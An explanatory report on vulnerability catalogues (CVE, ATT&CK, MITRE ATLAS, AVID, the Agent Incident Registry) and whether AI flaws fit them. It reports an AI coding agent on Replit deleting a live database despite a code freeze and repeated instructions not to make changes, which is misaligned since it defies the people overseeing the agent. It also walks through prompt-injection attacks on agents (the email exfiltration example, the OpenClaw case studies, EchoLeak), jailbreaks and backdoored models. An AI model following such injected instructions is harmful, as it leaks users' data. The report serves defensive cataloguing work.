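# Open vulnerability catalogues for AI systems and the risks of publishing executable attacks

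## What do CVE and ATT&CK do, and what is an attack on an AI agent?

A vulnerability catalogue is a shared list of known security flaws, each with its own identifier. The main one for ordinary software, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened to the public in 1999. A companion work, ATT&CK, describes attackers' goals and methods. Both began at MITRE, a not-for-profit company that gives the US government technical support. Similar catalogues now exist for artificial intelligence. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) liken the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) to CVE, and MITRE's ATLAS to ATT&CK. An entry may describe an attack in general terms, and may also contain the attack itself, ready for anyone to run against an AI agent, which is an AI system that acts through tools such as email or a browser. The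 people who build and use the catalogues disagree about how much an entry should contain, and they draw heavily on the experience of software security in their arguments.

### One flaw under three names

In the late 1990s MITRE protected its own network with scanners and intrusion detection systems from many vendors, and its staff could not combine the results. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, showed why with a 1991 flaw in the Network File System (NFS), software for sharing files between computers. The flaw let an intruder reach files by guessing their handles, or internal references. One vendor's database listed it as "nfs-guess", and a rival's scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT, a US centre that publishes security advisories, covered it with other flaws in a notice titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Only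 someone who read all three descriptions closely could tell that they overlapped.

Counting vulnerabilities didn't help either. The scanner ran 13 checks related to NFS, CERT had issued 6 advisories, two databases held 20 and 4 entries, and nobody could say how many NFS flaws there were. In Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), Christey recalled a tool advertised as scanning for 400 vulnerabilities that checked for about as many separate problems as one advertised as scanning for 200.

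If every database links its entries to one common list, 20 databases need 20 translation tables. If MITRE had instead written a table for each pair of databases, n databases would have needed n(n − 1)/2 tables, or 190 for 20 databases.

Mann and Christey wanted each entry on this list to hold only a unique name and a description good enough to tell one flaw from another. Every further field would have given vendors something else to disagree about. They had tried to record exactly which operating systems each flaw affected, for MITRE's own use, and had given up. As a precedent they cited chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, more than eighty years before Mendeleev published his table. A common list would lose some precision, because one vendor's entry might cover several flaws on the list or overlap with only part of one, but Mann and Christey thought this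 acceptable.

By April 1999, MITRE's draft of the CVE list contained 663 flaws. Its sources included scanners, an intrusion detection system and an exploit database from a well-known hacker site, according to *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999). The public list followed in September with 321 entries, and the CVE Program's *History* records an editorial board of 19 members. Baker and colleagues conceded that any public discussion of flaws may help an intruder, but judged the benefits larger. Security specialists have argued over the point ever since.

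### Inside a CVE record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability narrowly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) or availability (whether the system works). Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers. The authority is often the product's own vendor, which has the first right to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and the vendor declines or does not respond within 72 hours, another body assigns it. To limit duplicates, authorities assign separate numbers to vulnerabilities that a vendor could fix independently, and a single number to products that are vulnerable because they share the same code.

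Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, makes a good specimen. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to write logs of events. The affected versions also processed special expressions inside the logged messages. An attacker who could get such an expression into a log could make the program fetch code from a server of the attacker's choosing and run it. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), has these main parts:

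| Field | Content for Log4Shell | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2021-44228 | A year and a serial number, neither of which indicates severity |
| Dates | Reservation on 26 November 2021, publication on 10 December 2021, latest update in October 2025 | The number existed two weeks before the public record did |
| Assigner | Apache Software Foundation | Maintainer of Log4j |
| Description | One paragraph on the mechanism and the repaired versions | Tells this vulnerability from similar ones |
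| Affected versions | A range starting at 2.0-beta9, with exceptions for repaired releases | A program can compare it with installed software |
| Weakness types | Three CWE numbers, the first for handling untrusted data unsafely | Groups the vulnerability with others like it |
| References | About fifty links | Lead to advisories, fixes and technical detail |
| Credit | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud Security Team | Names the finder |
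| Additions by CISA | A severity score of 10 and a note of active exploitation | Help others decide what to fix first |

Few of these fields are compulsory. The CVE Program's *Changes Coming to CVE Record Format JSON and CVE List Content Downloads* (2022), which introduced the current family of formats, required an identifier, affected products and versions, and public references, but left severity scores and credit optional. The assigning authority writes the core of the record, and the CVE Program's format rules allow other approved organisations to append their own sections. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did so for Log4Shell. CISA also added the vulnerability to its separate catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 10 December, the day the record came out.

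The record contains no attack, but it links to some. In its own copy of the entry, *CVE-2021-44228*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) labels several of the references "Exploit". In ordinary software, then, working exploits are published outside the catalogue, though readers can reach them with one click.

Records also change and can be inconsistent. NIST's change history shows an early description that covered Log4j up to version 2.14.1. Apache later extended the description through 2.15.0 and then excluded several repaired releases. But the structured version list marks 2.15.0 as unaffected, so a person reading the description and a program reading the list could reach different conclusions about that release.

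### Type, score and analysis

Newcomers often confuse CVE with three other systems connected to it. One is Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which names types of mistake. The first type listed in the Log4Shell record, CWE-502, is rebuilding program objects from data that an outsider may have tampered with. Many unrelated products can contain this same mistake. The security company Sophos describes CWE as a list of broader categories that MITRE derives from the vulnerabilities in CVE.

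The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts the answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. CISA's answers for Log4Shell produced a 10. An attacker could reach the vulnerable component over a network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by a user. The effects could spread beyond that component, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability were all high. A CVSS score of this kind measures how severe a vulnerability is in general, and even a vulnerability scored 10 does not threaten a company that does not run the affected product.

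MITRE never intended a CVE entry to tell a system administrator what to do. An older edition of the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* excludes risk, impact and fixes from the list and points readers to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NVD analysts add scores, labels on the references, and machine-readable product names. For Log4Shell, the named products include some from Cisco, Siemens, Intel and Apple. These names matter because a hospital or a factory may own a device that contains Log4j without ever having heard of Log4j.

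### Attackers' methods

Attackers usually use a vulnerability only to get in. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) describes an attack on a US federal agency that had not patched a server against the Log4Shell vulnerability. The attackers got in through it in February 2022, two months after the fix came out. They set the antivirus program to skip the main disk and installed software that mines cryptocurrency. Then they moved to a second machine through Windows' built-in remote-desktop function, collected passwords, created their own administrator account and set up hidden connections so that they could return. CISA noticed suspicious traffic in April while reviewing old network data.

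ATT&CK gives each step of such an intrusion a standard label at three levels, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action. A technique is the way of achieving it, with sub-techniques for finer distinctions. A procedure is what a particular attacker did. In the federal case, the attackers tried to use a standard Windows utility to copy the memory of a Windows process that holds login secrets, but an additional antivirus product stopped them. The tactic was Credential Access, which means getting hold of logins. The technique was OS Credential Dumping, the sub-technique specified that process's memory, and the procedure was the attempt to copy it with that utility.

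The CVE number applies only to the first step, which a software update would have prevented. Most of the later steps used administrative functions that worked as intended, so there was no vulnerability to patch and the defenders' best hope was to detect the intruder. MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to help with this kind of detection. It was part of a research project on spotting intruders already inside a Windows network, and MITRE used it to test whether the project's sensors worked. ATT&CK draws mainly on public reports of real intrusions, along with some published research on new techniques that resemble what attackers commonly do.

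By October 2026, ATT&CK had grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems, according to that month's release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The notes also mention new techniques that involve AI. MITRE sometimes reorganizes the categories, so anyone comparing an old report with a new one has to match up the different names. For example, CISA had filed the antivirus trick under Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April, according to that month's edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

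### What defenders get from a shared list

The most obvious benefit of CVE and ATT&CK is a common name for each entry. A scanner's alert, a vendor's repair notice and a colleague's email can all carry the same CVE number, so a program can link them without interpreting their text. ATT&CK numbers help people communicate in the same way. In SC Media's example, a team that reports "T1078 Valid Accounts" doesn't need to explain that the intruder logged in with genuine credentials. Common names also help teams identify duplicates. Dozens of vendors published notices about Log4Shell, and because their products shared the vulnerable code, a security team could treat the notices as one problem with many repairs.

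Automatic matching needs an inventory of the software an organisation runs, down to components such as Log4j. A program compares each item with the affected versions in the CVE records. The documentation of one such tool, sbom-cve-check, describes how people then assess whether a matched vulnerability is relevant to their systems and how much harm it could do. Matching also depends on stable version numbers, which most software has.

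Shared lists also let buyers compare defences. Once MITRE had linked several scanners to the draft CVE list, Baker and colleagues could see which entries each scanner covered, and they found gaps between the scanners and the exploit scripts on the hacker site. Companies make similar charts with ATT&CK, marking the techniques their monitoring should catch. These charts show only intended coverage, so somebody still has to carry out an attack, or a harmless version of it, to find out whether a product detects it.

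### An attack by email

An AI agent is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model receives text and produces text. To give the model tools, the software watches its output for requests in an agreed format, such as a request to open a mailbox. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This loop continues until the task is finished. The agent works with whatever authority its user has granted, which often includes access to the user's own accounts.

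Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The software fetches the messages and passes them to the model. One message, from a stranger, contains a request to find a certain document and send it to an outside address. The model now has the user's request and the stranger's request in the same stream of text. If it treats the stranger's request as part of its task, it outputs a request to search the user's files and then a request to send an email with the document attached. The software carries out both. The mail server handles the email as a normal message from a properly logged-in account, and the user may still receive a good summary.

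This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system follows them instead of its user. It is similar to Log4Shell in that text a program should only have recorded caused the program to act. Prompt injection is harder to fix, though. Apache removed the feature that processed expressions in log messages, but an agent has to read text and act on it to do its job. A user may legitimately ask it to "do what Anna's email says". Developers train models to disregard instructions from untrusted sources, which makes the attack fail more often but doesn't rule it out.

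People often use "jailbreak" for the same thing, and the two attacks can appear together, but a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is typically the person typing. For example, someone who wants instructions for making a weapon might present the question as part of a story or role-play until the model answers. In the email case, the user is the victim, and the stranger need not ask for anything forbidden, because agents routinely send documents to outside addresses at their users' request. A model that refused every dangerous question could still forward the file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* places jailbreak prompts among inputs that the surrounding application should detect or contain, a view that affects whether such attacks can have CVE numbers.

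Security specialists call the exact text, file or code that makes an attack work its payload, and a minimal working demonstration a proof of concept. To exploit Log4Shell, an attacker needed both a suitable expression and a server hosting code. The payload for the email attack can be a sentence or two of everyday English, so a catalogue entry that quoted it word for word would contain most of the attack.

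## Which open catalogues cover AI systems, and what does an entry record?

Three open catalogues cover attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems. ATLAS lists attackers' methods, AVID collects reports of flaws, and the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which appeared in 2026, lists publicly disclosed events that involve AI agents. An entry about a method can stay general, while a report of a flaw or an event usually needs some detail of what somebody typed, sent or ran. Adding the catalogues' totals would give a meaningless number because each counts a different thing. The same flaw can also appear in several of them under different names, much as the NFS flaw did in the 1990s.

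### ATLAS

In 2020 Microsoft's red team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them, targeted an internal machine-learning model that approved requests for cloud resources. Without touching the model's code, the team sent it queries until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS* recounts the exercise, which is now a numbered case study in ATLAS. ATT&CK had no technique for copying a model through its public interface, because it covers attacks on computers, networks and accounts.

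MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors published a separate list for such attacks, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Fourteen of the tactics came from ATT&CK, so analysts who knew ATT&CK could read most of the new matrix. CyberDefenders lists the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, as unique to ATLAS. AI Model Access covers how an attacker comes to query or possess a model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparation such as training a copy of the model or planting a backdoor.

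ATLAS is available as a data file as well as a website. According to the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ATLAS tactics, techniques, and case studies data*, the file holds the version number, tactics, techniques, mitigations (countermeasures) and case studies. A second file defines the format of a case study, and the website checks uploaded case studies against it. MITRE also offers the data in STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about threats, so security products can load it without anyone retyping it. ThreatQ, for example, has an add-on that imports the techniques and case studies as feeds.

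A technique entry describes a method without tying it to a product. A case study describes one attack on one system and lists the techniques in the order the attacker used them, so a defender can check which steps their own monitoring would have caught.

ATT&CK draws mainly on real intrusions, but much of what specialists know about attacking AI comes from laboratories. In September 2025 MITRE added a "technique maturity" field to separate the two. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. One incident is enough for a "Realized" rating, so the field does not show how often attackers use a technique or how reliably it works.

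The same release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, which MITRE had developed with the security company Zenity. They include planting false content in an agent's memory, changing its settings, reading passwords from its configuration files, and getting it to send data out through its own tools. MITRE also renamed an older technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name fits attacks like the email one, where the mail tool works properly and the agent uses it on a stranger's behalf.

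ATLAS has grown quickly since then. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques (about 170 with sub-techniques) and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. A later count in EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS* gives 16 tactics, 178 techniques, 68 case studies and 37 mitigations, and the 178 almost certainly includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to a MITRE project with banks, security firms and other companies. ATLAS now comes out monthly, so anyone who cites a total needs to cite the release too.

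### How attacks on OpenClaw became techniques

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that acts on its user's computer and accounts, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. Researchers published a series of attacks on it in early 2026. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) released an investigation of four of these attacks, dated between 25 January and 3 February, and gave each a case study.

In the first (AML.CS0048), a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The agent's configuration file contained credentials for other services. The researcher could also type into the chat window to make the agent run its skills, with full administrator rights inside its container (a walled-off part of the computer). In the second (AML.CS0049), a proof of concept, researchers placed a poisoned skill in a public registry. Instructions hidden in the skill led the agent to run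 the researchers' code on the user's machine. The researchers also exploited weaknesses in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

The third attack (AML.CS0050) needed one click on a link. The linked page changed the agent's settings, turned off user confirmation for actions, and ran commands on the computer itself instead of inside the container. In the fourth (AML.CS0051), the security company HiddenLayer put instructions in a web page and imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model called a tool that could run anything, and the resulting script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts. The attacker could then send the agent new commands from a remote server.

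An analyst turns an event into an ATLAS entry by splitting it into steps and matching each step to a technique. In the one-click attack, the visit to the page matches User Execution: Malicious Link, the change of settings matches Modify AI Agent Configuration, and the breakout matches Escape to Host. If no technique matches a step, ATLAS has a gap. Zenity gives the earlier example of SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an ordinary developer service. That case study led to a new technique called AI Service API.

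The one-click flaw also has a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253, tied to particular versions of OpenClaw. OpenClaw users need the CVE record to find out whether to update. Developers of other agents would learn more from the ATLAS entry, because any agent is at risk if an attacker can rewrite its settings.

MITRE reported seven new techniques from the investigation, but its table of techniques, weaknesses and countermeasures doesn't mark which ones are new. Several techniques in the table, including Modify AI Agent Configuration, had been in ATLAS since September. The table lists countermeasures for three techniques, including Modify AI Agent Configuration and Escape to Host, as "Still Under Investigation". A technique can therefore have a name and number in the catalogue some time before anyone can advise how to stop it.

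MITRE also combined all the attack paths into one graph to see where they crossed. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these crossings "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. The most common were prompt injection, the agent's use of its tools, and changes to its configuration. Defenders can reasonably start with these. But the graph covers only four attacks, all carried out by researchers within a fortnight, so it is limited evidence of what attackers are most likely to do.

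### AVID

AVID covers a broader range of problems than ATLAS and focuses less on attackers. One of its older reports, AVID-2025-R0002, describes a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model gave biased ratings to the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]", and its critics named India and Iraq among the countries affected. The report, which Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, contains a one-line description, a paragraph of detail, a link to the model's page, and labels for the type of problem (ethics, bias, group fairness) and the stage of development (deployment). CVE would not list this problem because it did not involve a security breach.

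AVID originally had two kinds of entry. A "vulnerability" described a general problem, and one or more "reports" recorded particular instances of it. When Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the site, it showed 40 vulnerabilities, none newer than 2023, and only 10 reports.

Later in 2026 the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance rebuilt the catalogue and narrowed it to general-purpose AI, meaning generative models, the tools for building on them, and the applications and agents built with those tools. The rebuild added 277 reports, according to Majumdar in *What's New in AVID*. AVID has paused adding "vulnerabilities" because specialists don't agree on what the word means for AI.

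The 277 reports came from several places:

- published CVEs in software that AI systems depend on, taken from a security newsletter
- published CVEs in OpenClaw
- results from automated tests of models, using tools such as garak (which sends a model known attack prompts and logs its failures) and Inspect AI, along with jailbreak scans from a service called 0DIN
- failures that companies such as Wiz and Mindgard had reported

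An AVID report may therefore be a copy of a CVE record or a set of test results. Majumdar's examples include a prompt injection in GPT Academic that let an attacker run code and a path traversal vulnerability in a program called DB-GPT. Path traversal, which exposes files outside the intended folder, is a long-familiar kind of bug that can also occur in programs without AI. The figure of 277 measures how much AVID gathered in one place, and many of those flaws already had an identifier elsewhere.

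Most of this gathering is automatic. AVID's software tools can fetch an ATLAS case study, or an NVD entry by its CVE number, and convert it into an AVID report. They can also convert results from garak and Inspect AI. Another tool takes a web address and has an AI agent read the page and draft a report ready to submit. Majumdar built it because nearly everyone who submitted flaws in the early days disliked filling in the long form. One weakness of this tool is that its agent is likely to encounter prompt injections on pages about them.

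Before the rebuild, AVID classified every record under its own scheme of security, ethics and performance. It now keeps a library of schemes, stored in a format that security teams already use to share threat data, and organisations can add their own. One report on the GPT Academic flaw could carry a CVSS score for the security team, an ATLAS technique for the people who test defences, and a company's internal risk category for its managers, all based on the same evidence. But two organisations can also classify the same reports differently and get totals that don't match.

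### AIR

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing software, reportedly deleted a company's live database, even though the owners had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. There was no attacker, so ATLAS has no technique for it, and there may have been no vulnerability in CVE's sense either. AIR lists the event as AIR-2025-0061.

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) comes from researchers at the software company Anaconda. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vendors' notices, academic work, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records.

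Every record needs a source that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event. The curators set aside 52 leads that failed this test. Where the original source had disappeared, they could accept a secondary report at medium confidence, and they did so for 30 records. Readers can check where each record came from, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't guarantee the source was right.

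A record has fields for the kind of system, how independently it acted, what triggered the event, who or what took the harmful action, any safeguard in place, and the consequences. If the source doesn't cover a field, the curators mark it unknown. In 390 of the 487 records, the source doesn't describe how the safeguards performed, and no record establishes how much access the agent had to its tools. These are some of the most useful facts for anyone designing an agent, but public accounts usually leave them out.

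AIR is narrower than AVID in other respects. It excludes bias audits, so the film example would not qualify. It also excludes jailbreaks that only produce text, unless they cause a concrete failure of security or of a safety control. AIR counts a whole campaign as one record, so a malware operation with a thousand victims counts the same as a single deleted database.

The most important distinction in AIR is between realised and demonstrated harm. Harm is realised only when a real party suffered a real consequence. A researcher who breaks into a live product has demonstrated that harm is possible, and the record stays in the "demonstrated" group unless somebody else was affected. Kumar and colleagues separately record how each event came to light:

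| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempt outside any test | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: a flaw or threat reported so that the vendor could act | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records in the first two rows, and in 5 of the 285 in the last two. Two of those five were tests that reached outsiders. In one, researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. In the other three records, private data or working credentials were exposed, including a release token that somebody used to publish an unauthorised version of a software package.

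AIR and ATLAS use nearly the same words for different things. "Realized" in ATLAS means that an attacker somewhere has used a method, while in AIR it means that somebody was harmed in a particular event. A failed attack can count as realized in ATLAS but not in AIR. The Replit deletion counts only in AIR.

### Why AIR's figures are not failure rates

Across the whole catalogue, 184 of 487 records (38%) involve realised harm. This is a share of recorded cases, not the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of attempts, and nobody knows how many times people ran agents between 2022 and 2026 without anything going wrong.

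The 38% share with realised harm depends heavily on who publishes. If researchers had published none of their findings, the 285 records in the last two rows would be missing and the share would rise to 89%, even though agents would be no more dangerous. Who reports also explains the gap between the upper and lower rows. People who lose a database are reporting harm that has already happened, whereas researchers who warn a vendor are usually trying to get the flaw fixed before it causes any.

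Of the 336 records Kumar and colleagues examined in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) had realised harm. A single research website, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336, none with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The same problem weakens the catalogue's evidence that more autonomous systems cause more harm. Among those 336 records, harm was realised in 8% of cases involving simple assistants and 54% of cases involving fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records came from researchers, while a much larger share of the records on autonomous agents came from real attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares with realised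 harm were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the least autonomous systems to the most. Autonomy may still affect harm, but these records aren't enough to determine whether it does.

AIR is more useful for finding out what kinds of things can go wrong. For instance, it includes 92 safety failures, while InjecAgent, a well-known test set, has none because an attacker triggers every one of its cases.

### The OWASP list and the AI Incident Database

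OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list is often mentioned alongside these catalogues, but it contains ten categories rather than individual flaws or events. The first is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker's content redirects the agent's goal, and the second is Tool Misuse and Exploitation, in which the agent uses a tool unsafely but within its permissions. Kumar and colleagues assigned these categories to the 451 AIR records that fell within the list's scope. They assigned more than two categories per record on average, which suggests that agent failures seldom have a single cause.

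The AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, covers harm from all kinds of AI. Its incidents range from a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian to facial recognition that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Each entry is an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and may include several news reports. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to a count cited by Krawczyk and colleagues. Nearly every record names the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the system itself. Technical causes are optional and contributors fill them in unevenly, so the database is more useful for finding out who was harmed than for finding technical details, such as which tool an agent called just before the harm.

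### EchoLeak in CVE, ATLAS and AIR

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could follow the instructions and leak internal data to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything in the email. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the attack as a chain of steps that got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a filter built to catch prompt injection. The security company Aim found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Aim published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw (SiliconANGLE, *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025).

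Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 in April and published the record on 11 June, according to GCVE (2025), a public database that republishes CVE records. The record describes the flaw in one sentence as command injection in Copilot that lets an outsider obtain information over a network. It omits the email and the retrieval step. The weakness type is CWE-74, a broad category for injection. The record has a hyphen in place of a version number because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers have no version to compare. Unlike Log4Shell's record, which named the finder, this one has no credit field, and Aim appears only in a link.

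ATLAS techniques cover EchoLeak's method even if nobody writes a case study of the event. The hidden instructions match the technique LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect. The collection of company documents matches Data from AI Services, one of the techniques added in September 2025. MITRE might split the steps differently, but no technique entry would establish that Copilot was ever vulnerable or that Microsoft repaired it.

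The event's identifier in AIR is AIR-2025-0039. Kumar and colleagues code it as demonstrated because no source has documented harm to a customer, even though the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it a "real-world" exploit. They class Copilot as an "assistant", the lowest of four levels of autonomy, because it acted only while answering a user's question.

| | CVE | ATLAS techniques | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
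| Subject | One vulnerability in one product | Methods that work on many products | One disclosed event |
| How the attack worked | "Command injection", with a broad weakness type | General description of each step | Crafted email, retrieved during a user's session |
| Seriousness | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD | Maturity of the method in general | No score |
| Actual harm | No exploitation, in CISA's assessment of June 2025 | Whether any attacker has ever used the method | None documented |
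| Role of the user | "None" | Varies by technique | User has to start a Copilot session |

Both severity scores are based on the assumption that the attack needs no user action, and SiliconANGLE described it the same way. According to AIR's more exact account, the victim doesn't have to open or click on the email but does have to ask Copilot a question. The CVE record omits that detail, which a company would need to work out which employees had been exposed.

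Some information is missing from all three. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. They argue that it should trace the whole sequence that led to the harm, including the agent's messages, its use of tools, what it read from and wrote to memory, and which parts of the system trusted which others. For EchoLeak, that would mean logging the user's question, the documents Copilot retrieved alongside the email, and the point where company data left. Such a log would help other developers find the same weakness in their own products, but it could also contain confidential documents and the attacker's exact text. The experts named data leakage as one of the risks of such detailed reporting.

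## Can a flaw in a model or agent be identified and scored like a software bug?

EchoLeak's CVE record has a hyphen where the version number would normally go, and its two severity scores differ by almost two points. CVE was designed for software that people install. It works best when a flaw has a distinct cause and is in a product with versions, when anyone with an affected version can repeat the test and get the same result, and when the maker can fix the flaw so that the test then fails.

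The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, make only some of this compulsory. A record must name at least one product and the type or cause of the vulnerability. Authorities are to assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and they need only "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability is real. But scanners need version numbers, and a buyer who wants to know whether an update worked needs a test with a clear result.

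Four kinds of flaw in AI systems meet these assumptions to very different degrees:

| Flaw | Product with versions | Distinct cause | Repeatable test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A framework runs code hidden in a model file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Update the framework or use a safer file format |
| Prompt injection in an agent product | Yes, if customers install it | Partly | Often only as a success rate | Can block one route to harm |
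| A jailbreak that works on several vendors' models | Several products, many of them hosted | Unclear | Often only as a success rate | Each vendor has to retrain or add filters |
| A model with poisoned weights | Yes, a particular file | Yes | Yes, for someone who knows the trigger | Replace the file |

A bug in a framework is the easy case because the framework's maintainers can list the affected releases and publish a fix, as they would for any other program. For example, many Python programs save models as pickle files, which can run code when opened. An attacker who gets someone to load a doctored file can take over the machine, regardless of what the model in the file does.

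A prompt injection can be catalogued nearly as well as an ordinary software bug. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces a record for one in GitLab, a platform for software developers, with exact ranges of affected versions, such as 17.8 up to but not including 17.8.2. In August 2026 a CVE record appeared for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of components for building agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step at which a person approves code and run the code on the agent's machine. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, users should upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later. The upgrade repairs the approval step but doesn't make the model better at ignoring a stranger's instructions, so another tool with a weak approval step could expose the same user again.

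Of the flaws in AI systems, jailbreaks fit CVE's rules worst. If one prompt gets past the safeguards of five companies' separately trained models, the rule of one number for shared code would not apply. The prompt could end up with five numbers, and someone would need another list to connect them. It may not qualify for a number at all, though, because the rules advise against treating a way around "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. That exclusion applies to spam filters and antivirus programs, and arguably to a model's safeguards.

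### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should go to frameworks and applications, and almost never to models. A model's weights are the values it learned in training, and on their own they are an inert file. NVIDIA proposes two tests for whether a model should get a CVE number. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it.

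For most known attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both questions. An attacker who can send a model unlimited queries and see detailed outputs can train a copy of it. An attacker may also work out whether a person's record was in the training data, or get the model to reproduce text it memorised. These attacks work on models in general, and the application can hinder them by restricting access, monitoring queries or returning less detail. NVIDIA compares them to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through an insecure website. The database works as designed, so the vulnerability number is assigned to the website's software.

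*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes an early case that supports this view. Proofpoint's email filter received CVE-2019-20634 because outsiders could use its scores to copy the model and look for messages the filter would let through. The remedy was to limit the information the product gave out, which didn't require changing the model.

The SQL comparison is less convincing on repairs, because an agent's developer can't separate a stranger's email from the agent's instructions as reliably as a web developer can separate a visitor's text from database commands. For an agent, "fix the application" often means reducing the damage an attack can do.

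NVIDIA's first test also depends on what a model is supposed to do. NVIDIA says that a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", but vendors train their models to refuse some requests, and a model that complies with one has not done what its vendor intended. The second test is harder to dismiss, because users would learn nothing from a separate CVE entry for every model saying that someone can jailbreak it. A record of one jailbreak that works on the March version of a model and fails on the April version would be more useful, at least to a company that can choose between them.

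NVIDIA allows one exception, for models with a backdoor that an attacker has planted by slipping doctored examples into the training data. Such a model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned model is a particular file that a company can search for and delete, and CVE's rules permit a number for a product that someone has modified to become malicious. NVIDIA still thinks that checks on where data and files came from will often work better. A CVE record would also leave gaps, because a user who doesn't know the trigger can't test for the backdoor, and developers who have adapted the poisoned model may have published versions under other names with the backdoor intact.

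### The CVE Program's position

Under CVE's rules, a numbering authority may not refuse to assign a CVE number solely because the technology is AI or runs in the cloud. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign one. The rules define vulnerabilities to include conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", which is broader than confidentiality, integrity and availability.

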